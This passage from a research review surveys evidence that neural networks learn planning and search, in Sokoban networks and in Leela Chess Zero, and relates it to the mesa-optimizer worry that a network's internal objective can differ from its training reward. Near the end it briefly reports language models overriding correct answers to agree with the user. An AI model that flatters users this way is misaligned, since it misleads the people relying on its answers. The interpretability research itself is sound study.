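A network could pass the tests for future moves, editing and extra computation without comparing two plans. Extra computation, for instance, also helps a heuristic that needs several rounds to carry information across a board. Comparing plans makes a process a search, and it is the hardest of the four to demonstrate.

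### A network that plays better if it waits

A few months before Hubinger and colleagues published their argument, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tried to detect planning from behavior alone. They were willing to count a network as planning if it imitated a planner almost perfectly, whatever happened inside it. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra computation time.

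Sokoban suits such tests because mistakes are often permanent. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull it back, so a box in the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area.

Guez and colleagues trained networks by reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Their best network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), stores a stack of maps, each with one number for every square of the board. Its three layers update each square's numbers from its neighbors' numbers, using the same weights for every square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps the maps from one move to the next.

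After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory. ATreeC, which has a tree search built into its layers, solved 57%. The researchers then made trained DRC networks wait for up to ten moves at the start of a level. Waiting gave the networks more rounds of computation but no new information about the level, and they solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

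Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. The researchers suspected that a large set contains easier levels that prepare the network for harder ones. The 2019 toy model leaves out this benefit of task diversity. If easy levels reward an incomplete planning procedure, they may help gradient descent reach a complete one, which Hubinger and colleagues had thought would be difficult.

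With 10,000 training levels, the full network's success rate was 6.5% lower on new levels than on training levels. For a small version with one layer that ran once per move, it was 33.5% lower. The full network's smaller drop may support Hubinger's view that larger networks find more general solutions, but it may instead come from having time to plan, because the full network performs nine layer updates in sequence instead of one.

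### Strong chess without a hand-written search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a chess network could play if the search was done before training. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A single copy of Stockfish would take about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict them. During play, the network rates every legal move and a short program picks the one with the highest rating, but no program steps through the positions that might follow.

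| Player | Hand-written tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
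| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Only about 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. Its play confirms Shah's 2019 guess that a large enough network could play chess well without a hand-written search. But hand-written search still adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger transformer would close the gap to Stockfish.

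These results don't show what the transformer does internally. When the researchers varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters fixed, it solved 54.7% of puzzles with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They noted that deeper networks may be able to carry out more steps of an iterative computation such as search. But heuristics that build on other heuristics also need depth.

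The transformer sometimes draws won games because it has no record of its earlier moves. In an overwhelming position, several moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, so it may start one winning plan and then switch to another. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that chooses moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero, without the engine's tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

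"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

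The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed but a weaker network's output hardly did. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced a 50% probability of the right move to 13%, on average. Doing it to the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the probability only to about 37%.

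The researchers also found how some of this information travels. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the square where their piece would land, the probability fell by at least as much in 60% of the puzzles in this test. A probe on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

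Leela therefore represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela considers multiple sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though the depth varies greatly with the position.

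Leela is a weaker test of the 2019 argument than it may seem, because its training favored look-ahead directly. Its developers trained it to match the choices of a tree search guided by an earlier version of the network. They didn't specify how the network should match those choices, but the training targets already reflected the consequences of future moves.

### When heuristics overrule the look-ahead

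Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often works out the right move and then plays another. They converted the activations after each layer into move preferences, as if the network had stopped there. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer did not, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

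The network also looked ahead in these failures. Information about the third move still affected the output, and a probe could read the move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87.3% of the positions required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favored moves that kept the player's own king safe and limited the opponent's threats.

The researchers then adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It now solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety was sometimes useful.

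When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training procedure's own tree search on the 8,648 positions, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective didn't cause the network's mistakes. They concluded that the network had learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and applied it in positions where it doesn't. Leela therefore combines a learned look-ahead procedure with heuristics that sometimes override its answer.

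### Pacing to get more computation

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters, closely following the 2019 Sokoban setup. They trained it on 900,000 levels, with a reward of 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and a penalty of 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network solved 4.7% more levels when it waited for six moves at the start. When it didn't wait on the levels it could solve only by waiting, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which earned a quick point but often made the level unsolvable.

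The network also learned on its own to get more computation by pacing. At the start of some levels, the agent walked in a small loop without touching a box, although each step reduced its score by 0.1 points. The researchers recorded 13,702 loops and replaced each with the same number of waiting moves. In at least 60% of cases, the agent's next 30 or more moves were the same as those it would have made after the loop. Making the agent wait for six moves at the start also removed about three quarters of the early loops.

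The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for the medium levels.

The researchers looked for the plan itself by training probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box from there. They then edited the activations so that the probe gave a different direction, and the box went that way 43.7% of the time. Because some directions would have ruined the level, they also counted a success if any of the three alternatives worked, which raised the figure to 77.8%. In a nearly empty level, they forced the network onto a roundabout route for four moves. As soon as they stopped, it switched to a simpler route, which suggests that it kept revising its plan.

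Taufeeque and colleagues considered the evidence that the network represents a plan conclusive, but they could not find two plans represented at once, or any value used to choose between them. They thought the network's behavior strongly suggested search, but they could not rule out a heuristic that runs over several steps.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent that plans must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences and let them guide its actions. They trained their own DRC network for 250 million steps and used probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

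The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" signal to squares on the short route and a direction signal to one square at the start of the long one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. They tried 200 levels of each kind and counted how often the network solved the level by the long route.

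| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random edit | Box's path | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Further evidence came from making the agent stand still for five moves. The probes' predictions of its eventual route improved over the 15 additional rounds of computation this allowed. During training, the network started to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes became able to read these plans.

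Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the plan first follows a shorter route that is blocked, then changes to a longer one. In others, the network reassigns a box to a different target. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, which resembles a bidirectional search. In an ordinary search, starting from both ends saves a lot of work. With three options at each of ten steps, a search from one end may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, while two searches of five steps examine 243 each.

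The edits are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it rests mainly on selected examples. In these examples the network appears to evaluate its plans, but they don't show what makes it abandon a route.

### How the Sokoban circuit builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues answered much of that question by examining the weights of the 2024 network. The network has 96 maps of the board, 32 in each of its three layers. In 59 of these, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent a planned route. A "box right" channel, for example, has a high number on each square from which the network plans to push a box to the right.

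Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 maps reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Suppose a target is three squares to the right of a box and two squares below it. The network builds a plan roughly as follows.

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board raise the path values near the box and near the target. These are the first pieces of a route from each end.
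2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the pieces by copying a high value to the next square. A high "right" value spreads to the right from the box and to the left from the target. Weaker kernels copy it into the map for another direction, which creates a turn. Because the straight kernels are stronger, a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and targets add negative values that stop the route from running through them.
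4. If a route reaches a dead end, the same kernels spread the negative value back along it. The route fades, and a weaker alternative at the last junction can grow.
5. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other. If "down" is slightly stronger than "right", it soon eliminates "right", and the rest of the route adjusts.
6. Further channels turn the box's route into steps for the agent and extract the next one, which the network plays.

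When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a separate set of long-term channels until the first box has passed, so the two plans don't suppress each other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by interfering with them. In one level, the network abandoned a route that hit a wall. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, it planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this in comparable situations from 512 levels and kept the network from abandoning the route in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. When they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes remained active.

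The circuit also explains why waiting helps. A value can spread by only one square per layer update, and the network performs nine updates per move, so long routes need several moves to form. If the agent starts walking before the two ends meet, it may push a box the wrong way. On larger boards, the values fade before the ends meet. The original network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, but after the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 × 25.

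This resembles the maze solver that marks cells outward from the entrance, but it runs from both ends and can erase its marks. The network uses the same kernels on every square and in every round, so it needs only a few copies of the procedure, as one would expect from the compression argument. The researchers found path channels and the kernels that extend them in four other networks they trained from different random starting points, and most of these also had the mutual suppression.

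### Does the circuit search, and for what?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing between the results. The path channels represent positions along a route, and the kernels encode where a push moves a box. The preference for straight lines determines what the network explores first. Activation strength acts as the value, because activations get stronger for a route that reaches a target and weaker for one that hits a wall.

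On this evidence, the network searches in a modest sense. It extends alternative routes, detects failures and keeps one candidate. But it compares routes mostly through local competition on individual squares, and heuristics strongly influence the outcome. For example, if two routes are equally good, the circuit favors some directions over others. Moving the agent by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

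Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, say that the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Their conference slides call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, which is harder to find in this network.

The network does not give longer routes a lower score, even though training favored short solutions by subtracting 0.1 points per step. The researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's memory so that both routes were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was three squares short and the other two, it chose the shorter one. The choice depends on which route connects to the target first and how strongly. The network usually chooses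 short routes only because they take fewer rounds to complete.

The preference for short routes is therefore part of how the search runs, not a separate score. The goal of reaching a target is somewhat easier to locate, because particular weights start routes at targets and stop them there. If changing those weights to respond to a different object made the network push boxes to that object, the goal would be at least partly separable from the planning, though less cleanly than in a hand-written chess program. In the slides, the researchers say only that they can identify "sort of a value function".

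The network fits Shah's idea of a system that doesn't divide cleanly into two parts better than it fits the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer. But it does show that a network's internal criterion can differ from its training reward, which was the original worry. The difference is harmless here because the network still solves the puzzles and usually takes the short route.

### How far this goes beyond small games

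These findings show that training can produce look-ahead, and in Sokoban something close to a search, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose games in which search should help, with fixed rules, a fully visible board and mistakes that a player often can't undo. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that were hard to solve without look-ahead, and cautioned that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly.

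The DRC architecture also helps. Its maps have the same layout as the board, and its kernels cover only neighboring squares, which suits a game where a push affects only neighboring squares. In the 2019 experiments, a recurrent network without such maps solved only 74% of levels. Recurrence also lets the network continue a plan from one move to the next, which removes much of Vendrov's objection. Taufeeque and colleagues note that transformers or other networks might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban.

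Some evidence of planning comes from settings other than a DRC network playing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report signs of it in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Leela isn't recurrent either, but it has only 15 layers in which to look ahead. It is still an open question whether a generic network learns to plan in a generic environment.

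The evidence from language models is more fragmentary. Taufeeque and colleagues cite research showing that language models represent words they haven't written yet, in tasks such as writing poetry or planning how to stack blocks. These representations can be part of a plan, but they don't show that the model compared several plans. The most detailed explanations in this research also apply only to the prompts that researchers studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

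Other work suggests the same mixture as in Leela. Sandmann and colleagues point to language models whose middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers replace, either because the prompt contains false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user. They also cite evidence that networks can do arithmetic with heuristics instead of a general algorithm. A short, exact procedure works for every sum, but its short description was evidently not enough to make training find it.
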